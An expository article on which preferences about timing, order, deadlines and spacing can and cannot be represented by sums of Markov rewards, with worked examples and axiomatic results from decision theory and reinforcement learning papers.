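# Preferences about timing and order: what additive reward functions cannot represent, and the alternatives

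## What are trajectories, rewards and preference orders?

An agent, meaning anything that makes choices (a person, an animal, a computer program), can care about when events happen and in what order, as well as which events happen. Someone who asks permission and then enters a house has done the same two things as someone who enters and then asks, but most hosts would rank the two visits very differently. Two fields have formal tools for stating such rankings. Decision theory, which philosophers and economists share, starts from comparisons between options and studies when numbers can represent them. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error, a designer attaches a numerical reward to each step, and the program tries to collect as much reward as it can. The question here is how far such rewards can represent an agent's comparisons when timing and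 order matter.

### States, trajectories and rewards

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where a robot stands, what it carries and how full its battery is. At each step the agent takes an action and the world moves to a next state, often with some randomness. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) defines a transition as the triple of state, action and next state. A trajectory is a chain of transitions, each starting in the state where the previous one ended. Asking and then entering is therefore a different trajectory from entering and then asking.

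The standard model that combines these pieces is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, the actions available to the agent in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A modeller can usually meet this condition by including the relevant history in the state. For example, if a door locks after three wrong codes, the state has to include the number of failed attempts as well as the fact that the agent is standing at the door.

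A Markov reward is a number that depends only on the current step (state, action, next state) and not on anything earlier. The return is the sum of these numbers along a trajectory. Many models also include a discount factor, usually written γ and usually between 0 and 1, which multiplies later rewards once for every step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A courier robot collects a parcel (reward 2), crosses the street (reward 0) and hands the parcel over (reward 5). With γ = 0.9, its return is 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 6.05. Working backwards gives the same answer. The return from the third step is 5, from the second step it is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and from the first step it is 2 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 6.05. So the return from any step is that step's reward plus γ times the return from the next step.

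If the robot idles for one step before the handover, the reward of 5 contributes only 0.729 × 5 and the return drops to about 5.65. Without discounting (γ = 1), the return is 7 whether it idles or not. A discount factor below 1 therefore builds in a preference for good things to happen sooner and bad things later.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a reward like this. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. These are conditions on preferences, so we first need to specify which preferences are involved.

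### Dates, orders and intervals

A preference is date-dependent if it depends on when the agent reaches a state. For example, someone who wants tea at four o'clock would rather have it at four than at two or six. An impatient person, modelled with a discount factor below 1, would prefer it at two.

An order-dependent preference depends on which of two states the agent reaches first. For example, a person might prefer that the agent ask before entering a room rather than after, regardless of the time of day or how much time passes between asking and entering.

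Some preferences concern how much time passes between events. For example, a patient may need to take two doses of a medicine at least six hours apart. Doses at 8:00 and 14:00 are fine, and so are doses at 11:00 and 17:00. Doses at 8:00 and 12:00 are too close together, even though the order is the same and the first dose is still at 8:00.

One way to tell these preferences apart is to change a schedule and see who is worse off. Moving the whole day back by an hour makes the tea drinker worse off but doesn't affect the host or the patient. If the pause between two events is shortened but their order stays the same, only the patient is necessarily worse off. Ordinary instructions often combine these kinds of preference, such as "finish the course by Friday, take each pill after a meal, and leave six hours between pills."

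### Preference relations and lotteries

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "the agent prefers A to B". The notation A ≽ B usually means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent between them if both hold.

A preference relation is complete if, for any two options A and B, at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds. It is transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C. When there are finitely many options, a preference relation has both properties if and only if each option can be given a number so that A ≽ B exactly when A's number is at least as high as B's.

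Those numbers record only how the options rank, so they can't settle which of two gambles is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. Suppose one pair of options has the numbers 2 and 4 and another pair has 0 and 5. A coin toss over the first pair averages 3, and a coin toss over the second averages 2.5. If 5 is the top number, replacing it with 10 leaves the ranking of the options unchanged, but the second toss now averages 5 and comes out ahead.

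The remedy is to ask the agent about the gambles directly. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and pA + (1 − p)B stands for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern put four conditions, or axioms, on preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
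- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.
- Independence: A ≽ B holds if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every lottery C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

Their theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function that assigns each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

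All of the axioms can be disputed. Completeness rules out gaps, which are pairs of options that an agent neither ranks nor judges equally good. A person who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana is indifferent between them, but a person who cannot compare justice with mercy has a gap. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires anyone to fill such gaps. The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with circular preferences poorer.

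Continuity seems wrong to people who say that no chance of 10 dollars is worth any risk of death, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would presumably cross a road to pick up a 10-dollar bill. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 result by Melvin Hausner about dropping continuity. If the other three axioms hold, expected utility still ranks lotteries, but each utility is a list of numbers, and the agent compares two lists by their first entries, moving to the next entry only when there is a tie.

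Independence is the axiom that people are best known for breaking. Bowling and colleagues illustrate it with two coins that have the same bias. One gives you an apple on heads, the other gives you a banana on heads, and both give you chocolate on tails. If you prefer apples to bananas, you should prefer the apple coin, whatever the bias is.

In the 1950s Maurice Allais described choices in which many people violate independence. Suppose someone draws one ticket from a hundred. The first choice is between 2,400 dollars for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34 and 2,400 dollars on the rest. Many people take the certain sum. The second choice is the same, except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing in either option. Many of the same people now choose the gamble. This switch violates independence because both options changed in the same way.

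These disputes are about risk and comparability, not timing. Continuity and independence are conditions on lotteries, so they don't apply when an agent compares only sure outcomes. The essay *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* notes that the only axioms such an agent can violate are completeness and transitivity.

### Whole trajectories as outcomes

The axioms also don't specify what an outcome is. It can be a prize, a holiday or an entire trajectory from first state to last. Suppose a visitor likes asking and then entering best, walking away second, and entering and then asking least, and is indifferent between walking away and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the best trajectory and a 1/4 chance of the worst. If the best has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, walking away must have a utility of 3/4. Any other scale with the same relative spacing represents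 the same preferences. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 3 gives 1 for asking first, 0 for walking away and −3 for entering first, which is convenient because leaving things alone scores zero.

The visitor's preference about order breaks none of the axioms, because the two orders are different outcomes and the utility function gives them different numbers. The same goes for tea at four and tea at six, or for doses four and six hours apart. More generally, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that the theorem applies to all finite trajectories with no extra assumption, and that the four axioms alone allow any ordering of trajectories, including odd ones. For example, an agent might reach a hall through either of two rooms, and prefer the left exit if it came through the first room and the right exit if it came through the second. This agent is rational by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard,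 but it has to remember how it got to the hall.

Caring about time is also different from two failures of coherence, preference cycles and time inconsistency. An agent has a preference cycle if, at a single moment, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. An agent is time-inconsistent if its ranking of the same future options changes merely because time has passed. *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, gives the example of a person who, a week ahead, chooses an 11-minute massage on the 31st over a 10-minute one on the 30th, then reverses the choice when the 30th arrives. Either failure can occur without the other, since this person may have a transitive ranking every day, and an agent with a cycle may keep the same cycle for life. Someone who has always wanted tea at four, and still wants it then when four o'clock comes, cares about time but shows neither failure.

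The difficulty begins when the utility of a trajectory must also be the sum of the rewards for its steps. Any utility function can meet this requirement if the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before. Bowling and colleagues show this by defining the reward for a step as the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history without it. These differences add up to the utility of the whole trajectory, counting the empty history as zero.

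Suppose that, on the visitor's scale, asking without entering is worth 0.2 and entering without asking is worth −4. Asking first then earns 0.2 and entering afterwards earns 0.8, for a total of 1. Entering first earns −4 and asking afterwards earns 1, for a total of −3. These totals are right only because entering earns 0.8 when it follows asking and −4 when it comes first.

A reward of this kind need not be Markov, so the agent or its designer may need a complete memory of the past to compute it. Ten successive choices between two options produce 1,024 possible trajectories, and the axioms allow each one's utility to vary independently. A fixed reward for each option at each step takes only twenty numbers, which cannot reproduce every pattern of 1,024 utilities. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, and also Bowling and colleagues, therefore add a fifth axiom to obtain a sum of Markov rewards.

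A Markov reward can give the visitor 0.8 for entering after asking and −4 for entering without having asked only if the state they enter from records whether they have asked. Otherwise, entering gets the same reward in both cases, and the rewards for the remaining steps have to account for the whole difference in total reward between the two trajectories.

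## Which differences in timing and order does a sum of rewards miss?

Which differences a sum of rewards misses depends on whether the rewards attach to states or to the moves between them, and on whether the agent discounts later rewards. The simplest case has state rewards and no discount.

### Reordering the same states

Over a fixed number of steps, an undiscounted sum of state rewards gives every rearrangement of the same visits the same score, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. We call this property reordering invariance. For example, suppose an agent spends one step in a state G, which earns a reward of 5, and two steps in a waiting state W, which earns 1 per step. The total is 7 whether the agent visits G at step 1 (5 + 1 + 1) or at step 3 (1 + 1 + 5). With different rewards, the two totals would still be equal.

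Some people want order not to matter. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2020) includes the axiom that an agent who doesn't discount is indifferent to swapping two entries in a stream of rewards. If the entries are the welfare of successive generations, the axiom means treating all generations equally.

The fixed number of steps matters because undiscounted totals over an endless future are usually infinite. Comparing running totals doesn't always rank the choices. In an example that Jonsson adapts, one choice yields the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other yields c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …, where c is between 0 and 2. The first stream is ahead by 2 − c after every odd number of steps and behind by c after every even number, so neither stays ahead.

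Reordering the same states can also change the total reward when rewards depend on transitions. If an agent can go straight from asking (A) to entering (E), a designer can reward the move from A to E and penalise the move from E to A. The path W-A-E then earns a higher total than W-E-A, even without discounting. Transition rewards can therefore capture the order of two events when one directly follows the other. The order is harder to capture when the agent passes through some common state in between.

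### When earlier arrival does score higher

Despite the tie at 7, a sum of rewards can represent caring about when an agent reaches a goal. There are at least three ordinary ways to give early arrival a higher total.

- Give a reward of 1 for every step spent in G, over five steps. An agent that arrives at step 1 and stays scores 5, and one that arrives at step 3 scores 3.
- Charge 1 for every step before the agent reaches G, and end the episode there. Arriving at step 1 costs nothing, and arriving at step 3 costs 2.
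- Give a single reward of 1 on arrival and discount by 0.9 per step. Arriving at step 1 scores 1, and arriving at step 3 scores 0.81.

The first two use no discount. They don't contradict reordering invariance, because the early and late trajectories are not rearrangements of each other. One contains more steps in G, or fewer steps of waiting. The trajectories tie only when the agent makes the same visits at different times.

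A penalty for each step has the side effect of making any ending attractive. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) discusses a textbook grid world with two terminal squares, a goal and a fire. If the fire is closer and carries no penalty of its own, an agent penalized for every step will walk into it.

A plain sum of rewards can also simulate discounting. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a designer can reproduce the effect of a discount factor γ by changing the chance that the interaction ends. If the interaction would otherwise never end, the designer can make it end with probability 1 − γ after every step. With γ = 0.9, the interaction continues past step 2 with probability 0.81, so a reward of 1 at step 3 has an expected undiscounted value of 0.81.

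### Asking and then entering

Suppose an agent starts in W and makes two trips, each to either A or E and back. There are four possible trajectories: ask twice, ask then enter, enter then ask, and enter twice. The visitor who thinks it polite to ask before entering prefers the second, W-A-W-E-W, to the other three.

Without discounting, every Markov reward gives W-A-W-E-W and W-E-W-A-W the same total, even if the reward depends on the whole transition. Both orders use the transitions W→A, A→W, W→E and E→W once each.

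A fixed discount factor g can break the tie. Write a for the value of an excursion to A, counted from the moment it starts. That is the reward for W→A plus g times the reward for A→W. Write e for the corresponding value of an excursion to E. The second excursion starts two steps after the first, so its value gets multiplied by g²:

value of a trajectory = (value of first excursion) + g² × (value of second excursion)

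| Trajectory | Value | With g = 0.9, a = 1, e = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, then ask | a + g²a | 1.81 |
| Ask, then enter | a + g²e | 1 |
| Enter, then ask | e + g²a | 0.81 |
| Enter, then enter | e + g²e | 0 |

For "ask, then enter" to be strictly best, it has to beat "enter, then enter". The second excursions are the same, so this requires a > e. It also has to beat "ask, then ask". Here the first excursions are the same, so this requires g²e > g²a, which for any positive g means e > a. No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions. (If g = 0, the second excursion counts for nothing, and asking then entering ties with asking twice.)

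When the agent returns to W, it faces the same options with the same rewards as before. If asking was worth more than entering the first time, it still is the second time, so an agent with a > e asks forever and never enters.

A designer can still rank the two orders correctly by choosing a > e and g < 1. The correct order then beats the other by (a − e)(1 − g²). With g = 0.99 this is about 2% of a − e, whereas "ask, then ask" beats "ask, then enter" by about 98% of a − e. The agent's preference for asking twice is therefore about 49 times as strong as its preference for asking first.

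This proof requires that the agent be in the same state W before both excursions, that the excursions take equally long, and that an excursion can be repeated. If the host answers only one request, "ask, then ask" is unavailable, and a > e with g < 1 does make "ask, then enter" the best of the remaining options. The discount factor must also be fixed, since a discount that varies from step to step can change the relative value of the two excursions. If W also records whether the agent has asked, it becomes two states, and the proof doesn't apply.

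### Either order, but one of each

Abel and colleagues proved a closely related result. Their environment has two states, each with the same two actions. The agent makes its first choice in one state and its second in the other, and its task is to choose each action exactly once. In the terms used above, "ask, then enter" and "enter, then ask" should both rank above "ask, then ask" and "enter, then enter".

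No Markov reward can rank both good trajectories above both bad ones. Suppose asking earns p in the first state and q in the second, while entering earns r in the first and s in the second. With discount g, the good trajectories are worth p + gs and r + gq, and the bad ones are worth p + gq and r + gs. Both pairs add up to p + r + g(q + s), which would be impossible if each good trajectory were worth more than each bad one. Abel and colleagues add that this holds for every discount factor.

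This differs from the ask-and-enter result. In the two-state environment, a reward function can make "ask, then enter" strictly best by rewarding asking in the first state and entering in the second, but it can't make the value of the second choice depend on the first. In the version that returns to W, no reward function can represent either task. Ordinary robot tasks have the same structure. *DeepDFA* (2026) describes a grid-world robot that has to visit a pickaxe and a gem at least once each, in either order, and handles the task by keeping a small record of progress alongside the robot's position.

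A designer can check a list of comparisons between trajectories with an algorithm instead of writing a new proof for each list. The return of a trajectory is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so every comparison is a linear inequality in those rewards. Abel and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy such inequalities, to either find a suitable reward function or show that none exists. The time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In the ask-and-enter example, the inequalities are a − e > 0 and e − a > 0, which cannot both hold, so the method would show that no suitable reward function exists.

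Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are for policies, which are rules that assign an action to each state, rather than for trajectories. In small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, they repeatedly drew 200 random sets of "acceptable" policies and checked whether some Markov reward would make the policies in each set better than all others. The share of sets with such a reward was below 100% in nearly every setting, and it fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Failures therefore aren't confined to hand-built puzzles, but the experiment is weak evidence of how often real tasks fail, because people don't pick their tasks at random.

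Some of these failures affect only options the agent wouldn't choose anyway. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) imagines an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down a level at any time but can't climb back. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100, and Pitis also assigns values to several routes that jump down sooner or later. With one state per path and a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that fit the values of the best behaviour give the high path −30 instead of 50 and the middle path −20 instead of 0, which reverses their order. Pitis shows that the same happens for every fixed discount factor below 1.

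Yet he also proves that, for any preferences that meet his axioms, some reward function with a fixed discount makes the right policy optimal. An agent that finds the optimal policy can therefore use this reward function without error, but one that has to choose among suboptimal policies may choose the wrong one. The proof doesn't cover the ask-and-enter case, because his framework assumes that an agent's preferences about what to do next don't depend on its history, and the visitor at W wants to enter only after asking.

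### Dates and the gaps between them

A fixed discount factor g distinguishes early rewards from late ones, but the comparison between two rewards depends only on their sizes and the gap between them. A reward x at step s contributes x × g^s to the sum, and a reward y at a later step t contributes y × g^t. Dividing both by g^s leaves a comparison between x and y × g^(t − s). An agent that takes 100 today over 110 tomorrow must therefore also take 100 in 30 days over 110 in 31 days.

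Many people choose differently. A common model of their choices is hyperbolic discounting:

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

With k = 0.25 per day, 100 today is worth 100 and 110 tomorrow is worth 110/1.25 = 88, so the person takes the 100. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, 100 in 30 days is worth 100/8.5 ≈ 11.8 and 110 in 31 days is worth 110/8.75 ≈ 12.6, so the person prefers to wait for the 110. The preference switches when the smaller payment is six days away, since 100/2.5 and 110/2.75 both equal 40.

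No fixed discount factor g reproduces this pair of choices because, as with asking and entering, they require one number to meet contradictory conditions. Taking 100 today over 110 tomorrow requires g < 10/11, but taking 110 in 31 days over 100 in 30 days requires g > 10/11.

The hyperbolic formula avoids the contradiction because its discount rate falls as the delay grows. *The additive property of the inconsistency degree in intertemporal decision making* (2010) gives this rate as k/(1 + kt) for a delay of t. In the example, the rate starts at 25% a day and falls to about 3% a day after 30 days. Under a fixed discount factor the rate is constant, so if the same factor applies to both payments, their value curves never cross.

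Both comparisons so far take place today, so the person has not changed their mind. They do so if they measure each delay afresh as time passes. After 30 days the payments are due now and tomorrow, and the formula again gives the 100 the higher value. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that a discount function that restarts in this way is consistent over time only if it is exponential, meaning proportional to a fixed factor raised to the power of the delay. A person who counted all delays from one fixed day could discount hyperbolically and stick to the plan, but the discount would then depend on the date as well as the time left until the payment.

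Falling discount rates can be reasonable. People may discount partly because a promised reward might never arrive. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that if the expected risk decreases with time, preferences should adapt to it. A fixed discount factor γ corresponds to a constant risk, as when the interaction ends with probability 1 − γ at each step.

### Improving sequences and spacing

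Discounting also fixes how an agent ranks different arrangements of good and bad. Suppose that three days bring rewards of 1, 2 and 3, in rising or falling order. The scores are:

rising: 1 + 2g + 3g²

falling: 3 + 2g + g²

The falling sequence scores higher than the rising one by 2 − 2g², which is positive when 0 ≤ g < 1. With g = 0.9, the falling sequence scores 5.61 and the rising one 5.23. With g = 1, both score 6 because the order of undiscounted rewards doesn't affect their sum. So no discount factor from 0 to 1 can represent the preference of a person who would like each day to be better than the last.

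Let a poor, a fair and a good day have the rewards p, f and h, and let g be the discount factor. The rising order beats the falling one only if (h − p)(g² − 1) > 0. If g is below 1, this requires a higher reward for a poor day than for a good one, so the agent would also prefer three poor days to three good ones. If g is above 1, the agent ranks the sequences correctly with higher rewards for better days, but it also prefers to put off any single treat for as long as possible.

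If one day leads directly to the next, a designer can use transition rewards to reward each improvement, but this needs care. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a runner who rewards herself whenever she is faster than the day before. Unless she also dislikes getting slower, her best plan is to slow down and speed up again indefinitely.

Spacing causes a similar difficulty. Suppose the state doesn't record when the patient who needs six hours between two doses took the last one. Moving the second dose from 12:00 to 14:00 then leaves an undiscounted total unchanged. With hourly steps and a discount g below 1, the move multiplies the dose's contribution by g², where the contribution is the reward for an hour with a dose minus the reward for an ordinary hour. That raises the total only if the contribution is negative, in which case skipping the dose would raise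 it further.

### Appointments and deadlines

Consider again the person who wants tea at four. Let an agent earn w for each step of waiting, x for the tea, and c for each step afterwards. If the tea comes at step t, and the agent discounts by g, the total works out as

total = P + Q × g^(t − 1)

where P and Q depend on the rewards, the discount and the horizon but not on t. As t increases, such a total always rises, always falls or stays level. Without discounting, over a fixed number of steps, it is a straight line in t, and the same holds. Either way, the total can't peak in the middle, so no choice of w, x and c makes four o'clock strictly better than both two and six.

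The same formula cannot represent a deadline. Suppose the agent must reach G by step 30, and every arrival time up to then is equally good. The totals for t = 1 and t = 2 must then be equal, which for a discount strictly between 0 and 1 forces Q to be zero. But that makes arriving at step 31 just as good as arriving at step 30. The same problem occurs without discounting, because the total is then a straight line in t, and if it is equal at two arrival times it is equal at all of them. Abel and colleagues give a deadline of this sort, reaching a goal safely in under thirty steps, as an example of a task that an ordering of trajectories can convey.

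A designer could use impatience as a rough substitute for a deadline. The agent would usually hurry, but it might take the wrong risks. Suppose one route reaches G at step 20 for certain, and another reaches it at step 5 or step 40 with equal chances. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount of 0.9, the safe route is worth about 0.14 and the risky route about 0.34, so the agent takes the risky route and misses the deadline half the time. With a penalty of 1 per step instead, the agent takes the safe route, because the average arrival times are 20 and 22.5. But it would still prefer an even chance of arriving at step 1 or step 37, which averages 19, to a certain arrival at step 20.

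One way to get a deadline from a plain sum is to let the environment enforce it. If the episode always stops after step 30, an undiscounted reward of 1 for reaching G gives a return of 1 for any arrival by then and 0 otherwise. But *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that an agent that can't see how much time has passed experiences the cut-off as a random event that could happen in any state. If it spends a whole episode of T steps in its starting state, it will conclude that this state ends the episode with probability 1/T, whereas if it always leaves at once, it will conclude that the probability is zero.

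The agent also can't adjust its choices to a deadline if its state records only its position. It should head for a goal eight steps away when ten steps remain but do something else when only five remain, and it can't tell these situations apart. The paper fixes this by including the remaining time in the state, so that the same position with ten steps left and with five steps left becomes two states with different values.

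## Which preferences over trajectories can a reward function represent exactly?

Each failure so far needed its own proof. A general answer would be a set of conditions that preferences meet exactly when a suitable reward function exists. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and add one of three increasingly strict conditions. Stricter conditions rule out more preferences, but the remaining preferences take fewer numbers to describe. In the table, t is a transition, h is the trajectory that follows it, and φ assigns a number to each state.

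| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of t followed by h | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anything | One per trajectory |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t) × u(h) | Two per transition |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) | One per transition |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(last state) − φ(first state) | One per state |

### Ignoring how the agent got there

Memorylessness requires that an agent's ranking of the possible continuations from a state not depend on how it reached that state. Let h be any trajectory that ends in a state s, let L and M be lotteries over trajectories that start in s, and write h·L for going through h and then facing L. The condition is:

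h·L ≽ h·M if and only if L ≽ M

The earlier agent whose choice of exit from the hall depends on which room it came through violates this condition.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that preferences satisfy the four axioms and memorylessness if and only if they have a utility function of the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t) × u(h)

where the empty trajectory has a utility of 0. The number r(t) is an ordinary Markov reward. The number m(t), which they call a reward multiplier, is positive and scales the value of everything that comes later. It works like a discount factor that can differ from one transition to the next.

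The proof uses the fact that a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit. A memoryless agent ranks the lotteries L that could follow a transition t the same way whether or not t comes first, so u(t·L) and u(L) represent the same preferences. They can therefore differ only by a shift of the zero point, r(t), and a change of unit, m(t).

Economists have used a similar condition since the 1960s, and Jonsson includes it among his axioms for streams of rewards. Under this condition, adding the same reward to the start of two streams must not change which one the agent prefers.

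Memorylessness still allows a trajectory made of two better parts to rank below one made of two worse parts. Suppose an agent enters a hall by a red door (reward 2, multiplier 0.1) or a blue door (reward 1, multiplier 2), then leaves by a left exit worth 10 or a right exit worth 5. The red door on its own is better than the blue door, and the left exit is better than the right whichever door the agent used. Yet red then left is worth 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, while blue then right is worth 1 + 2 × 5 = 11.

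### Adding up the parts

Additivity rules out such cases. It requires that, for any trajectories h₁ and h₂ that end where L and M start, any lotteries N and K, and any probability p,

p(h₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(h₁·M) + (1 − p)K

if and only if the same preference holds with h₂ in place of h₁. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that this is hard to interpret, and they offer one of its consequences as a guide. If some parts of a trajectory are fixed and others are still open, an additive agent can optimise each open part separately and ignore the fixed ones.

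A coin toss shows why additivity forces every multiplier to equal 1. An agent is indifferent between getting h on heads and nothing on tails, and getting nothing on heads and h on tails. Additivity allows us to put t in front of the heads outcome on both sides. The agent must then be indifferent between these two gambles:

- heads, t followed by h; tails, nothing
- heads, t alone; tails, h alone

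The first has an expected utility of ½[r(t) + m(t) × u(h)], and the second has an expected utility of ½[r(t) + u(h)]. Unless u(h) is zero, they are equal only if m(t) = 1.

So an additive agent is indifferent between a coin toss that gives it both parts or neither and a coin toss that decides which one part it gets. Someone collecting a pair of shoes would prefer the first toss, because a single shoe is useless. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 also violates additivity, although it is memoryless.

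Path-obliviousness is an even stricter condition. It applies when only the final result matters, as in chess or tennis but not figure skating or diving, where the performance counts. A trajectory's utility is then the potential of its last state minus the potential of its first. All four of the visitor's double trips start and end in W, so each has zero utility, and a path-oblivious visitor has no preference about asking first.

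These conditions also cover comparisons between trajectories that start in different states, which an agent never has to choose between. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that an additive agent's preferences over lotteries from one starting state determine its preferences about everything reachable from that state, because the utility of the later part of a trajectory is the utility of the whole minus the utility of the earlier part.

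### Which history gets delayed

Bowling and colleagues reach a similar result with an axiom about delay, which relies on using preferences alone to describe how much better one outcome is than another. If A is better than B by as much as C is better than D, then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so the agent is indifferent between a fair coin toss over A and D and one over B and C. Gambles with unequal probabilities can be used in the same way to describe one difference as, say, half as large as another.

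Their axiom, temporal γ-indifference, gives each transition t a number γ(t) from 0 to 1. For all distributions over histories A and B, the agent must be indifferent between two gambles:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise

This means that putting t in front of both A and B shrinks the difference between them to γ(t) times its original size.

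The axiom is easiest to understand when γ(t) = 1, so that both probabilities are one half. The agent has an equal chance of two histories, and t will delay one of them. Bowling and colleagues explain that the agent must not care which one is delayed, even if it likes one much more. Suppose a traveller has equal chances of a beach trip and a dental appointment, with an hour's wait before one of them. A traveller who doesn't discount is indifferent about where the wait goes, while an impatient one would rather have it before the dental appointment.

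Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the four axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there is a Markov reward r such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The theorem covers the usual kinds of return. Setting γ(t) to 1 everywhere gives an undiscounted sum, setting it to a constant below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and setting it to 0 occasionally divides the interaction into episodes. The theorem also applies to environments that aren't Markov, because the histories consist of the agent's observations and actions rather than complete states.

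Bowling and colleagues' theorem allows multipliers from 0 to 1, while Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's allows any positive number. Bowling and colleagues state that their axiom becomes equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any number from 0 up, but the equivalence fails at 0. After a transition with γ(t) = 0, the agent is indifferent between all continuations, even if it would prefer some to others on their own, and memorylessness forbids that.

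### Asking and entering with a varying discount

A discount that depends on the transition can make "ask, then enter" the best of the visitor's four double trips, which no fixed discount factor can do. It does so, for example, when asking is worth a = 0.5, entering is worth e = 1, and the multiplier on later rewards is 1 after asking and 0 after entering.

| Trajectory | Value |
|---|---|
| Ask, then ask | 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1 |
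| Ask, then enter | 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Enter, then ask | 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Enter, then enter | 1 + 0 × 1 = 1 |

Entering is worth more than asking, but entering on the first trip multiplies the value of the second by 0. Any multiplier below 0.5 would make "ask, then enter" strictly best, so the example also fits Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's theorem.

This solution works only with exactly two trips. With three, the agent gets the highest total, 2, by asking twice and then entering, while entering on the second trip gives 1.5. It always saves entering for its last trip, and it enters then even if it hasn't asked. If the trips never end, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's results imply that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, provided that every policy has a well-defined value. Such a policy does the same thing on every visit to W.

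The solution also fails if the visitor cares about what to do after a mistake. Suppose a visitor who has asked would rather enter than ask again, while one who has entered without asking would rather ask late than enter again. Both choices are made in W, so memorylessness requires the same ranking for both. But the first preference requires e > a and the second requires a > e. A multiplier of 0 after entering doesn't help, because it would make the visitor indifferent between asking late and entering again. No Markov reward represents these preferences, even with a discount that varies by transition, unless the state records more than the visitor's presence in W.

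Bowling and colleagues show that the two-state task of choosing each action exactly once violates their axiom for the same reason, because the better second action depends on the first action.

Attitudes to risk can have this effect too. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the chances are equal, always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the random reward always gives a total of exactly 1. An agent that ranks strategies by subtracting more than twice the variance from the average prefers the second strategy, so it has to remember the random reward.

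### Memoryless preferences that no fixed discount fits

The cliff walker in the 2019 paper by Pitis has memoryless preferences, but no fixed discount can represent them. The values of four routes that end on the low path show why:

| Route | Value |
|---|---|
| Middle, then jump down at once | 80 |
| Middle, one more step, then jump down | 70 |
| High, then jump down twice in a row | 70 |
| High, one more step, then jump down twice | 60 |

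With a fixed discount γ, the second row requires a step on the middle path to earn 70 − 80γ, and the last row requires a step on the high path to earn 60 − 70γ. The middle step earns 10 − 10γ more, which is positive for every γ below 1. So any such reward function ranks staying on the middle path above staying on the high path, which is the reverse of the intended order.

Different multipliers for different steps solve the problem:

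| Step | Reward | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 10 | 0.9 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay middle | 0 | 0.875 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay high | 25 | 0.5 |

Staying high forever is now worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and one more high step before jumping down twice is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. The other values in the example are also correct.

Pitis derives this form of utility from his own axioms, which concern pairs of a starting state and a policy instead of trajectories, because a trajectory leaves out risks that didn't materialise. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody has a good trajectory but a bad policy, and it isn't obvious which of the two a preference should be based on. One of Pitis's axioms, dynamic consistency, requires an agent to rank plans the same way just before and just after it takes an action.

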